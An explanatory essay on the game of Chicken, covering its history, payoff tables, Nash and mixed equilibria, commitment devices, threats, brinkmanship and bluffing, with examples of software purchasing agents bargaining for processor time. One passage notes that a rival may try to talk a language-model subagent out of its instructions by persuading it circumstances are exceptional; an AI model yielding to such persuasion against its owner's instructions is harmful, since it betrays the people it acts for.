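# Commitment, Threats and Bluffing in the Game of Chicken, and What Changes When Agents Can Read Each Other's Code

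## Recognising a game of Chicken

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither gives way. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In game theory, a game is any situation that can be described by listing the players, the choices open to each, and how much each player values every possible outcome. These values are called payoffs. Two governments with nuclear weapons can play a game in this sense, and so can two snakes, or two programs that want the same computer time.

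Chicken is usually pictured as two drivers racing towards each other down the middle of a narrow road. Each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the one who went straight wins and the one who swerved is the "chicken", or coward. If both swerve, neither wins or loses face. If both go straight, they collide.

### Where the image came from

American teenagers seem to have actually done this. The earliest printed use of "game of chicken" cited in *Games of Chicken from Hot Rodders to Politicians*, an article on the history of the phrase, is in a *Life* magazine photo essay of 7 November 1949. The photo captions describe two versions. In one, several youngsters ride in a single car, the driver gets up to 60 or 70 miles an hour and lets go of the wheel, and the first to grab the wheel or touch the brake loses. In the other, two cars approach head-on, each with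 its left front wheel on the white centre line, until somebody pulls over. In the film *Rebel Without a Cause* (1955), the drivers head towards a cliff, and the first to jump out of his car is the chicken.

The phrase soon became political. In January 1956 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told *Life* that getting to the verge of war without getting into it was "the necessary art", and his opponent Adlai Stevenson mocked this as "brinkmanship". In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959) compared brinkmanship to Chicken. He observed that people call the sport decadent and immoral when boys play it, though the boys risk only their own lives, yet each side admires the courage of its own statesmen when they play it with hundreds of millions of other lives.

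Biologists reached the same game by asking why animals with dangerous weapons so seldom use them on their own kind. Male snakes of many species, for instance, wrestle each other without using their fangs. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) simulated five fighting strategies on a computer, with 2,000 contests for each pairing. Their "Hawk" always fights dangerously and stops only when it is seriously injured or its rival retreats. Their "Mouse" runs as soon as its rival turns dangerous. Against a Mouse, a Hawk earned 80 points on average and another Mouse earned 29. Against a Hawk, a Mouse earned 19.5 and another Hawk lost 19.5. So an animal does best to attack a Mouse and run from a Hawk.

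Hawk-dove, the version that biologists now teach, has just two strategies, Hawk and Dove, and is mathematically the same game as Chicken. Maynard Smith recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that he invented hawk-dove in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when people often talked about hawks and doves.

### The standard table

A table shows everything that matters about such a game. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

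| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Go straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

We call this the standard table and its bottom right cell the crash. Both players rank the four outcomes the same way, from best to worst: winning (+1), both swerving (0), swerving alone (−1) and the crash (−10). Any conflict in which both sides have this ranking is Chicken, whatever the exact numbers. The game would still be Chicken if the crash were worth −1,000, and the averages that Maynard Smith and Price found for Hawk and Mouse fall in the same order.

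The two drivers' payoffs sum to zero in three of the cells, where one driver gains whatever the other loses, and to −20 in the crash. The drivers therefore have completely opposed interests in who wins but share an interest in avoiding a collision. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) treated this mixture of opposition and mutual dependence as the normal condition of international conflict, and pure opposition as a special case. A driver can extract a concession only because the opponent also wants to avoid the crash.

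### Telling Chicken from the Prisoner's Dilemma

The game that people most often confuse with Chicken is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which takes its name from a story of two suspects under separate questioning, each of whom does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. It takes a very small change to turn one game into the other. Keep the four numbers of the standard table and exchange the two worst, so that giving way alone now costs 10 and mutual refusal costs each side only 1:

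| | Other yields | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −10, +1 |
| **Refuse** | +1, −1​0 | −1, −1 |

Refusing is better whatever the other side does, because it brings +1 instead of 0 if the other side yields and −1 instead of −10 if the other side refuses. Two sensible players therefore both refuse and get −1 each, although they would each have got 0 if both had yielded.

This gives a short test. Suppose you knew for certain that the other side was going to refuse. Would you still refuse? In a Prisoner's Dilemma you would, since yielding to a refuser is the worst thing that can happen to you. In Chicken you would not, since the worst thing is the crash and you can still avoid it. (It is worth asking the opposite question as well: would you press on if you knew that the other side was yielding? If not, neither game is in play, because nobody is tempted to push.)

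Whether a game is Chicken or a Prisoner's Dilemma matters a great deal because it determines how you should respond to proof that your opponent won't cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma your best move is still to defect, but in Chicken the proof makes it best to swerve. Every tactic for showing that you cannot or will not swerve depends on the other side responding to such proof by swerving.

Suppose two heirs both want a painting worth £2,000. If neither insists, they sell it and take £1,000 each. If only one insists, that heir gets the painting and the other gets nothing. If both insist, they go to court, where each has an even chance of winning and the loser pays the whole legal bill of £20,000. Each litigant therefore loses £9,000 on average. Measured against the £1,000 from a friendly sale, the four results are +1, 0, −1 and −10 in thousands of pounds, as in the standard table. The calculation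 follows the general hawk-dove table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, where two animals contest a resource of value V and the loser of a fight bears a cost C.

If the legal bill falls to £1,000, going to court against a determined opponent is worth £500 on average, while giving way to one is still worth nothing. An heir who knows that the other will sue should therefore sue too. The lower legal bill alone has changed the game from Chicken to a Prisoner's Dilemma. The boundary between the two games lies where the cost of fighting equals the value of the prize, so anyone who misjudges that cost can mistake one game for the other.

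People disagree about real cases. Russell saw the nuclear standoff as Chicken, whereas the economist Alexander Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, treats it as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The dispute depends on whether a government that knows an attack is coming does better by attacking too. People who think a first strike would spare the striker much of the damage will see a Prisoner's Dilemma, while those who think any nuclear exchange would ruin both countries about equally, and that almost any concession is better than that, will see Chicken.

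The same test works for software. Suppose two firms each run a purchasing agent, a program that negotiates and makes bookings for its owner, and both agents claim a cloud provider's last block of fast processors for tonight. They can split the block. If one agent withdraws its claim before midnight, the other gets the whole block, and the agent that withdrew can still book slower machines elsewhere. If both claims stand at midnight, the provider sells the block to a third customer, the slower machines are gone too, and both firms miss a deadline. An agent that knew its rival would never withdraw should withdraw, so this is Chicken.

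The game is Chicken only if each side would rather withdraw than have both hold on. Suppose the rival firm owns spare machines, so a failed booking gives its agent a payoff of −0.5 instead of −10. That agent now does better by holding on whatever the other does, since −0.5 beats −1. The agent without spare machines has the same payoffs as before, and if it considered only those, it would think it had a chance of winning. But a rival that chooses sensibly will hold on, so the agent without spare machines should withdraw. An agent's designer therefore needs to estimate the other side's payoffs too, especially its payoff when both refuse to withdraw.

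### What stable play looks like

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950, is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. A pure strategy picks a single action with certainty.

A pure equilibrium of Chicken is a cell of the standard table where neither driver would gain by switching alone. When both swerve, either driver could gain 1 by going straight. When both go straight, either could gain 9 by swerving. When one goes straight and the other swerves, switching would take the winner from +1 to 0 and the loser from −1 to −10. Chicken therefore has two pure equilibria, one for each possible winner.

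It has another equilibrium in which the players leave the matter to chance. In a mixed strategy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* define it, a player assigns a probability to each pure strategy and lets a randomising device choose. A player has reason to do this only if both actions pay the same on average, because otherwise the better action would be the obvious choice. So let p be the probability that the other driver goes straight, and work out what each action is worth:

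Going straight: (−10 × p) + (1 × (1 − p)) = 1 − 11p

Swerving: (−1 × p) + (0 × (1 − p)) = −p

The two expected payoffs are equal when 1 − 11p = −p, which gives 10p = 1 and p = 1/10. The game is symmetric, so in this equilibrium each driver goes straight with probability 1/10. Both go straight and crash with probability 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. Exactly one swerves with probability 18/100, and both swerve with probability 81/100. Each driver's expected payoff is −p, or −0.1.

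Both drivers would do better if they always swerved, since each would get 0 and they would never crash. But this would not last, because each could gain 1 by going straight while the other swerved. A worse crash reduces the expected loss. If the crash payoff is −K instead of −10, the same algebra gives p = 1/K. At K = 1,000, each driver goes straight once in a thousand games, they collide once in a million, and each driver's expected loss falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

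Biologists often interpret the mixed equilibrium as describing a population in which a fixed share of the animals always fight and the rest always retreat. In hawk-dove, the share of Hawks settles at V divided by C. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* works through an example with a resource worth 2 and an injury that costs 10, where Hawks make up 20% of the population. For the heirs' painting, V is 2 and C is 20, so the share is 10%, which agrees with the calculation for the drivers.

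### Why players commit, threaten and bluff

The standard table doesn't determine which of the two pure equilibria the drivers will end up in. Their positions in it are identical, so any argument that one driver should win applies equally to the other. Game theorists have tried to solve the general problem of choosing between equilibria by refining the idea of equilibrium, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they have produced so many refinements that in many games each equilibrium has some refinement that justifies it.

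Something outside the payoff table has to break the tie. It may be a convention. In many species the owner of a territory fights and the intruder leaves, although at least one spider species does the reverse. It may be a signal that both players can see, such as a traffic light. Or one player may try to break the tie in its own favour by changing what the other expects. By the algebra above, the other driver does better to swerve if it thinks there is more than a one in ten chance (p > 1/10) that the first will go straight.

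A commitment is a step by which an agent removes or penalises its own later option to swerve, the famous example being to throw the steering wheel out of the window. A flexible agent has taken no such step and can still swerve or drive straight. A threat is a declared intention to do something harmful to both sides if the other does not comply. Schelling says that a commitment fixes a course of action, while a threat fixes a course of reaction, and he uses "threat" only for actions that the speaker would prefer not to carry out when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is therefore giving a warning, since she would want to call them anyway.

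A threat or commitment is credible if the agent would carry it out when put to the test. A bluff is a claim to be committed, made by an agent that would in fact swerve. Being credible is therefore different from being believed, and an agent can be either without the other. Even a sincere threat may not be credible, because an agent that is wrong about its own resolve bluffs without knowing it. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, and that they have also made threats they meant and then changed their minds "when the chips were down".

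Animals may well bluff too. Maynard Smith and Price reasoned that if most members of a species sensibly run from a reckless fighter, an animal can gain by faking uncontrollable rage, and the threat displays of some species do look like faked rage. But once most of the rage in a population is fake, animals gain by calling the bluff.

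## Deciding whether to commit, and making the commitment believed

It is easier to prove something true than something false, so the best way to be believed about a commitment is to have made one. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated this with a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him and the seller knows it, so when the buyer swears that he won't go above $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. If he now paid $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to him. All he has to prove to the seller is that the bet exists. (A forfeit of just over $4,000 would have been enough, since $4,000 is what he gains by buying at $16,000.)

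### Why fewer options can help

Having an extra option can hurt someone when others are trying to predict what they will do, though it can't hurt someone who decides alone, because they can always ignore it. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The seller holds out for $19,000 because the buyer is free to pay it, so the buyer does better once he has lost that freedom.

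In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea in practice. The essay later became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

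Some of his examples come from those years. Union leaders who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members until the members would throw out any leader who settled for less than $2. The leaders can then no longer prevent a strike by accepting less, and the management knows it. American negotiators gain a similar advantage when a law fixes their position and Congress won't meet again in time to change it. They would probably get a worse deal if they had full authority to compromise.

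In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling applied the argument to the American Department of Defense, which held that it should have plenty of options for responding to an enemy. He agreed with this principle but added a contrary one, that some options are an embarrassment. He thought that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone believes they have spotted an option the government forgot to close off.

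### The steering wheel as a game in two stages

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn gave the best-known illustration of this idea in *On Escalation* (1965). His skilful Chicken player gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is going fast.

Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, treats this as turning a one-stage game into a two-stage game. In the first stage, driver A decides whether to throw the wheel away. In the second, the two drivers play Chicken with whatever options they have left. Game theorists solve such a game by starting at the last stage and working back, a method called backward induction.

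If A has thrown the wheel away, driver B gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so B swerves and A gets +1. If A has kept the wheel, the drivers play the ordinary game, which has three equilibria, and A gets +1, −1 or −0.1 depending on the equilibrium. Throwing the wheel away is therefore never worse for A than keeping it, and it is better unless A was going to win anyway. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, reaches the same result for an army that can burn the bridge behind it. He sets the disaster payoff at −5 instead of −10, so the army gets +1 if it burns the bridge and expects −0.2 from the mixed equilibrium if it doesn't.

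Under the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", if one party could still have prevented an accident when the other no longer could, that party is responsible for it. Schelling observed that in bargaining the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the last clear chance to the other. In Chicken, if one driver can no longer steer, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

This works only if B is watching and A is the only driver who throws away the steering wheel, as Kahn himself pointed out.

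### Commitments, threats and promises

Throwing away the steering wheel is an unconditional commitment. Threats are conditional, and so are promises, which offer the other side a reward for complying. The condition matters because a union that will strike no matter what the employer offers gives the employer no reason to offer more.

Slantchev points out that a threat is expensive when it fails, because the threatener then has to carry it out, while a promise is expensive when it succeeds, because the promiser then has to keep it. The purchasing agents that both want tonight's block of processors could use either. One could threaten to outbid the other for every block next week unless it withdraws, though carrying out the threat would cost both firms a lot of money. Or it could promise to leave tomorrow's block to the other if the other withdraws tonight. But once the other has withdrawn,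 the agent that made the promise already has what it wanted from it, and would rather have tomorrow's block as well.

Promises and threats therefore both need something to bind the speaker, but they differ in who should have the power to release the speaker. For a promise, it should be the person who receives it. Schelling noted that companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company without it. For a threat, it should be someone other than the target, who would always grant a release.

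In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed what is now the usual test of whether a threat is believable. Every part of a plan must be the best choice at the moment it would be used, including moments that will never arrive if the plan works. Collins gives the example of a customer who threatens to complain about bad service. The company's payoff is 2 if it provides bad service and 1 if it provides good service. After bad service, the customer's payoff is −1 for complaining, which takes effort, and 1 for keeping quiet. The customer would keep quiet, so the company ignores the threat and provides bad service.

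The test also works in Chicken. Suppose B chooses first, in plain view, and A announces that it will go straight whatever B does. If B believes this, B swerves and A goes straight. Neither gains by changing its plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on A's plan for a situation that never comes up. If B did go straight, A would get −10 by keeping its word and −1 by swerving, so A would swerve. Selten's test rules out this equilibrium, leaving only the one in which B goes straight and A swerves. Game theorists call an equilibrium that passes the test "subgame perfect".

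If A has thrown away its steering wheel, the same announcement passes, because A can only go straight. A person's threat also passes if the person actually wants to carry it out. Schelling thought a show of vengefulness would work best for people who are in fact vengeful. A designer who can't rely on such a desire has to change the agent's options or payoffs. That takes three steps: deciding whether a commitment is worth making, choosing a device that binds, and making sure the other side learns of it in time and cannot undo it.

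### Whether to commit

The main danger is that the other side has already bound itself and the news hasn't arrived. Let q be the probability of this. Assume that a flexible opponent will see the commitment and swerve, and that two flexible agents who meet will both swerve. The payoffs to the agent making the decision are then:

| | Other side flexible (probability 1 − q) | Other side already bound (probability q) | Average |
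|---|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | +1 | −10 | 1 − 11q |
| **Stay flexible** | 0 | −1 | −q |

Committing is better when 1 − 11q > −q, which is true when q is below 1/10. At q = 5%, committing is worth 0.45 on average and staying flexible is worth −0.05. At q = 20%, committing is worth −1.2 and staying flexible is worth −0.2.

The threshold falls as the crash gets worse. If the crash payoff is −K instead of −10, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/K. An agent facing a crash payoff of −1,000 should therefore commit only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other side is still free, and few agents will be that sure about a stranger.

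The threshold also depends on the assumption that two flexible agents both swerve. If they would instead play the mixed equilibrium and get −0.1 each, staying flexible is slightly less attractive and the threshold rises to about 10.9%. If the agent expects to lose to a flexible opponent as well, perhaps because it has a reputation for giving way, the threshold is 2/11, or about 18%. If it expects a flexible opponent to give way even without a commitment, it should never commit, because committing would add the risk of a crash and gain it nothing.

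A designer estimating q can start by asking whether the other side has any means of binding itself. Schelling imagined a society in which some people belong to a cult that treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, only members can commit, so a member who meets an outsider can take q to be zero. Real actors also differ in their ability to commit. A democratic government, for example, can tie itself to public opinion in a way that a dictatorship may not be able to.

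An agent may do better if it can find out whether the other side is free before deciding. If it commits when the other side is free and swerves otherwise, it gets 1 − 2q on average. At q = 1/10 that is 0.8, compared with −0.1 for either choice made without checking. But the other side may commit while the agent is still checking.

### Choosing a device

The most direct way to commit is to remove the option of yielding. Slantchev's examples include Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat, and machines that retaliate without waiting for a human decision. Nobody can talk such a machine out of retaliating, even when it is responding to a false alarm, and a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a falling satellite. In a crisis, American bombers in the Cold War therefore flew to holding points outside Soviet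 territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack, so they went home if communications failed. An agent that withdraws when it loses contact is safe in the same way, but a rival can make it withdraw by jamming the channel.

An agent can also keep the option of swerving but attach a penalty to it. Suppose it posts a deposit of D that it forfeits if it swerves. When the other side goes straight, swerving now yields −1 − D and going straight still yields −10, so the agent will go straight only if D is more than 9.

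A deposit of 8, forfeited if the agent swerves, is worse than no deposit, because the agent would still rather swerve, at −9, than crash, at −10. An opponent that works this out will go straight, and the agent will lose 9 instead of 1. With a deposit of 10, swerving would bring −11, so the agent goes straight, and a flexible opponent that knows this swerves. For the two heirs who both want the painting, where one unit is £1,000, the deposit has to be more than £9,000, even though winning is worth only £1,000 more than a friendly sale.

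In general the deposit must exceed K − 1, so a worse crash requires a larger deposit. The other side must also be able to check that the deposit is large enough. If a rival wrongly believes that the agent would lose 15 in a crash, it will think that any deposit up to 14 leaves the agent free to swerve, and it may drive straight at an agent that is in fact bound.

It also matters who would receive the forfeited money. In the house sale, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggested making the third party hard to reach, or betting with so many people that it would cost too much to gather them all. Arranging for the forfeited money to be destroyed also works, because then nobody can be paid to give up a claim to it.

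Delegation leaves the choice to somebody with different instructions or interests. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the agent cannot offer more. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. Slantchev warns that the other side may not believe the delegate is independent. A ruler who controls his own parliament may assume that the American president controls Congress, and the real constraint then produces the deadlock it was meant to prevent.

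Reputation works like a deposit, except that an agent that backs down takes the loss in later standoffs. The reputation too must be worth more than 9 units. Suppose an agent with a firm reputation wins every later standoff, while an agent that has once backed down loses every one. The reputation is then worth 2 units per standoff, the difference between +1 and −1. If later payoffs count as much as present ones, it takes at least five later standoffs to bind the agent.

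For a reputational commitment to work, Slantchev says, the players must care enough about the future, expect to deal with each other for a long time, and carry their judgements over from one issue to the next. He thinks all of these conditions are hard to achieve. The outcome must also be public. An opponent can weaken the commitment by insisting on secret talks, or by mixing in so many other issues that no one can tell afterwards who gave way. A known end date also makes commitment harder. If an agent's owner will retire it on Friday, the agent has no reputation to protect that afternoon, and a rival that knows this can reason backwards from Friday to today.

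### Devices for software agents

Software agents have versions of all these devices. The simplest is fixed code. The purchasing agent's owner could write a program with no instruction for withdrawing a claim, so the program cannot withdraw the claim while it runs unaltered. But the owner may still be able to stop the program, replace it, or phone the cloud provider and cancel the booking. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that the published program is the one running. Whether the firm is bound depends on the whole arrangement, including who holds the passwords that could be used to cancel the claim.

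A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. It can hold a deposit and pay it out or destroy it according to rules that anyone can read. This suits the penalty device because both sides can see the size of the deposit and the condition for losing it. Yielding is still possible, so the contract binds only if the deposit is large enough. The contract also cannot detect a withdrawal at a cloud provider unless somebody reports it to the blockchain, so the commitment is no more reliable than whoever sends the report. Some contracts let a key-holder change the rules later. A contract also can't show whether the owner has insurance elsewhere that would refund the deposit.

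An owner can also delegate to a subagent, a separate program that handles a single negotiation under instructions that the other side can audit. This works only if the subagent cannot receive new orders before the midnight deadline and the parent agent has given up its own power to cancel. The other side can predict the subagent's behaviour from the audit if the subagent follows its instructions mechanically. But if it is a language model working from written instructions such as "do not withdraw unless circumstances are exceptional", a rival will try to persuade it that the circumstances are exceptional.

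Schelling would probably have seen the weakness in that instruction. He advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement in carrying out a threat, because when the time comes both sides will want a reason not to carry it out. He also advised tying a commitment to a principle instead of an arbitrary number. A union's claim that it will never accept less than $2.07½ is hard to believe, because it could just as well have chosen $2.02¼. The claim is easier to believe if the figure comes from a cost-of-living rule that the union has always defended.

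### Making the other side see it, and how commitments fail

Even a perfectly binding commitment can end in a crash if the other side takes it for a bluff and drives on. Suppose the other side is certainly flexible but has probability r of making this mistake. Committing is then worth 1 − 11r, compared with 0 for staying flexible, so it is better only if r is below 1/11. Two risks that would each be acceptable alone can also make committing the worse choice when combined. If there is a 5% chance that the other side is already bound and a 5% chance that a flexible opponent will drive on, the other side goes straight 9.75% of the time. Committing is then worth about −0.07, compared with −0.05 for staying flexible.

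**The other side may not see the commitment.** In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but hasn't yet told the Americans about it. An agent can suspect that its commitment went unseen if the other side's behaviour doesn't change at all. It can ask for an acknowledgement before it passes the point of no return, but the other side may have good reasons not to answer. Slantchev describes how King Boris III of Bulgaria spent two weeks in the woods during the Second World War, supposedly hunting, so that German threats over the deportation of Bulgaria's Jews could not reach him until the Jews were safely hidden. Public channels are harder to avoid, so an agent is safer posting its commitment where the rival's owner and other firms will also see it.

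**The commitment may be reversible.** In this case, the other side sees the commitment but keeps bargaining. It may ask who has the authority to make exceptions, approach the person holding the deposit, or suggest a reading of the commitment under which yielding wouldn't count as yielding. Schelling called this last tactic casuistry and noted that it can free an opponent from a commitment the opponent would rather have kept. A designer should look for such exits before a rival does, since the other side will treat any exit it finds as proof that the agent is still flexible.

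**A commitment may come too late.** Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter. Each letter binds its writer once signed but takes days to arrive, so both people may commit before either hears from the other. You can tell this has happened if you receive a commitment that was made before yours could have arrived. The other side may also be willing to yield but out of time. A protester who lies down in front of a bulldozer makes a fully credible threat once only the driver can prevent bloodshed, but the threat works only if the bulldozer can still stop. A software agent should therefore time its commitment by counting back from the last moment its rival can withdraw, allowing time for the rival to read the message, check it and get approval.

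**The target may be unable to respond.** A threat is useless against someone who can't hear it, can't understand it or can't control what they do next. Schelling recalled that Western diplomats in the early 1950s tried to tell Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, how his stubbornness would harm his country, and were unsure whether he took in what they were saying. A simple purchasing script with no withdrawal function can't respond to a threat either. It gives the same reply to every message, and a trial over something unimportant will usually reveal this.

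An opponent may also be unable to respond because someone has closed its way out. In the *Iliad* the Trojans keep trying to burn the besieging Greeks' ships, which, as Slantchev remarks, would have forced the Greeks to stay. The Greek general Xenophon avoided this mistake. He put his own men with their backs to a ravine when he wanted to deter an attack, but left his enemies a way to escape when he had to attack them. Before the purchasing agent commits, it should make sure that its rival can still book the slower machines.

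### Rapoport's objection

Not everyone thought people should learn these tactics. Kahn defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", which The New York Review of Books compared to the teenage game. The mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport attacked Kahn's book in his 1965 article *Chicken a la Kahn*, which the National War College in Washington reprinted for its own courses that September. According to Simpson's *Game Theory and Peace Research* (2018), Rapoport used Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma in the classroom to look for ways to promote world peace.

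Rapoport objected to treating such conflicts as contests of nerve. He had argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists take the hostility between the two sides as given and ask only how to win, not whether the contest should take place, and that each side's preparations confirm the other's fears. The numbers in the table can be questioned in the same way. Kahn held that a very undesirable peace might be worse than many wars, including some nuclear ones. If that were true of a particular dispute, giving way would be worse than the crash, and the dispute would not be a game of Chicken.

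The standard table gives Rapoport some support, because advice that is good for one driver is equally good for the other. If the designers of a large population of agents all follow the advice to commit when fewer than one in ten opponents are already committed, more agents will commit until the share reaches one in ten. This is the mixed equilibrium, with its occasional crashes. Although committing helps a single agent, the population's average payoff ends up slightly below the 0 that everyone would have got if nobody could commit and flexible agents always swerved.

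A single agent cannot get back to 0 by refusing to learn the tactic. If its rivals know that it never commits, they can safely commit against it every time, and it gets −1. Schelling also noted that the possibility of both sides committing at once is a reason not to commit, and the threshold of 1/10 quantifies this. Many of the commitments he collected are defensive. For example, American police officers of his day carried numbered tickets that nobody could erase, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer be frightened into letting him go.

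## Threatening and bluffing when resolve is hidden

Many agents cannot make it impossible for themselves to back down, as a driver can by throwing away the steering wheel. The cloud provider may let either firm cancel its claim until midnight, and perhaps neither firm can prove that it won't. Each firm then knows roughly how far it would go but has to guess about the other. Announcing "I will hold on whatever you do" achieves little while the firm is still free to back down.

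### Threatening a risk of disaster

Schelling proposed that a side in this position should threaten a risk of disaster instead of the disaster itself. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and most people now call it brinkmanship. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers, roped together, who quarrel beside a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. Another History News Network article describes a similar pair, one of whom starts dancing closer and closer to the edge. The dancer only has to convince the other that he will accept a greater chance of slipping, not that he would jump.

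Slantchev explains the idea with a game of chess that has an extra outcome, called disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. In one version, disaster happens whenever one player's queen and the other's knight have both crossed the middle of the board. Whoever crosses first is safe, because the other player would have to cause the disaster deliberately. In another version, a referee rolls a die each turn while both pieces are across, and disaster happens only on a six. A player might well cross second in this version, exposing both sides to a one-in-six risk every turn until somebody retreats. If the second piece to cross is the knight, its owner could even block its way back with another piece, so that only the opponent can end the danger.

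The purchasing agents face a similar risk if the provider might lose patience and sell the block to a third customer before midnight. An agent that keeps its claim at half past eleven accepts a few more minutes of that risk, and its willingness to do so is much easier to believe than a promise to ruin both firms.

### Critical risk

Suppose an agent can give way now and take −1, or hold on in the hope of winning. Let r be the chance that holding on ends in a crash, and assume that otherwise the other side gives way. Holding on is then worth:

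(1 × (1 − r)) + (−10 × r) = 1 − 11r

This beats −1 when r is below 2/11, or about 18%. The American analyst Daniel Ellsberg called this limit the critical risk. It equals the difference between the payoffs for winning and yielding, divided by the difference between the payoffs for winning and crashing. With a crash payoff of −1,000, it falls to 2/1,001, or about 0.2%.

The critical risk is higher than the one in ten at which the drivers were indifferent in the original game. Those drivers chose simultaneously, so a driver who swerved might lose nothing because the other had swerved too. In a standoff the other side is already holding on, so an agent is certain to lose 1 if it yields, and it will accept a slightly larger risk to avoid that.

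Ellsberg worked out these ideas in "The Art of Coercion", a series of public lectures in Boston in March 1959, and presented part of the analysis to the American Economic Association in 1960 as *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) points out that a threat is implausible because carrying it out would hurt the threatener, who therefore has to make it plausible enough. Threateners can do this by binding themselves, putting up forfeits, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational for them, or seeming irrational or actually being so, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. In the standard table, the victim should give way if the probability that the threat will be carried out is more than 2/11, so even a victim who is 80% sure that the threatener will back down should give way.

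Convincing an opponent that you are irrational is harder than it sounds. Slantchev recalls that President Nixon told Henry Kissinger it would be good if the Russians and the North Vietnamese thought Nixon was "out of control" and might use nuclear weapons, but the tactic didn't work.

An agent practising brinkmanship must choose a risk large enough to make a flexible opponent yield but small enough to bear if the opponent turns out to be committed. Slantchev calls these requirements the effectiveness condition and the acceptability condition. In the standard table, suppose the agent creates a crash risk of w and gives way if the opponent holds on and they survive. A flexible opponent yields if w is more than 2/11. Against a committed opponent, the agent gets −10 with probability w and −1 otherwise, for an average of −1 − 9w.

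Suppose there is a 30% chance that the opponent is committed. Yielding at once gives the agent −1. Threatening certain disaster, if the agent could bind itself to do so, would give it an expected (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × −10) = −2.3. Threatening a 20% risk of disaster gives it (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × −2.8) = −0.14. The smaller threat is much better because it works just as well on a flexible opponent and loses less against a committed one. A threat of certain disaster is worth making only if the chance that the opponent is committed is below 18%, while a threat with a risk just over 2/11 is worth making if that chance is anywhere up to 55%.

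In Slantchev's example, the same change extends the range only from 80% to about 83%. His defender loses 15 from war and 10 from surrender, so scaling war down gains little. Brinkmanship helps most when the crash is far worse than giving way. It also requires the risk to begin before the agent learns which kind of opponent it faces. Otherwise the agent would retreat from a committed opponent without running the risk, and a flexible opponent could pretend to be committed.

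Small risks also add up. One roll of Slantchev's die carries a 1/6 risk of disaster, just under the critical risk, so a player with the standard payoffs would accept it if the opponent were sure to retreat afterwards. If the opponent doesn't retreat, the next roll looks just as acceptable. A player who accepts four rolls this way, each time expecting the roll to be the last, faces a 52% chance of disaster. Before entering a standoff, an agent should therefore estimate how long the other side will last, and revise that estimate every time the other side stays in.

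### Why bluffing can work

An agent that gives way whenever the risk exceeds 2/11 can be bluffed. Suppose that 1 agent in 10 is truly committed and says so. Some flexible agents say the same, although they would back down if the other side held on. Let b be the share of flexible agents that bluff. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed, the chance that an agent claiming to be committed really is committed is:

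0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9b)

The claim is worth yielding to as long as this is at least 2/11, which is true when b is no more than 1/2. Out of 100 agents, 10 are then committed, 45 bluff and 45 say nothing. Someone who held on against all 55 claimants would win 1 from each of the 45 bluffers and lose 10 to each of the 10 committed agents. The total is −55, or −1 per claimant, which is exactly what yielding costs. (If the target could read each claimant's code, it wouldn't have to average over the two kinds.)

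A few committed agents can therefore let many flexible ones bluff successfully. If only 1 agent in 20 is committed, about 24% of the flexible agents can bluff. If more than 2 in 11 are committed, all of the flexible agents can. With a crash payoff of −1,000, about 1 committed agent in 500 is enough to make every claim worth yielding to.

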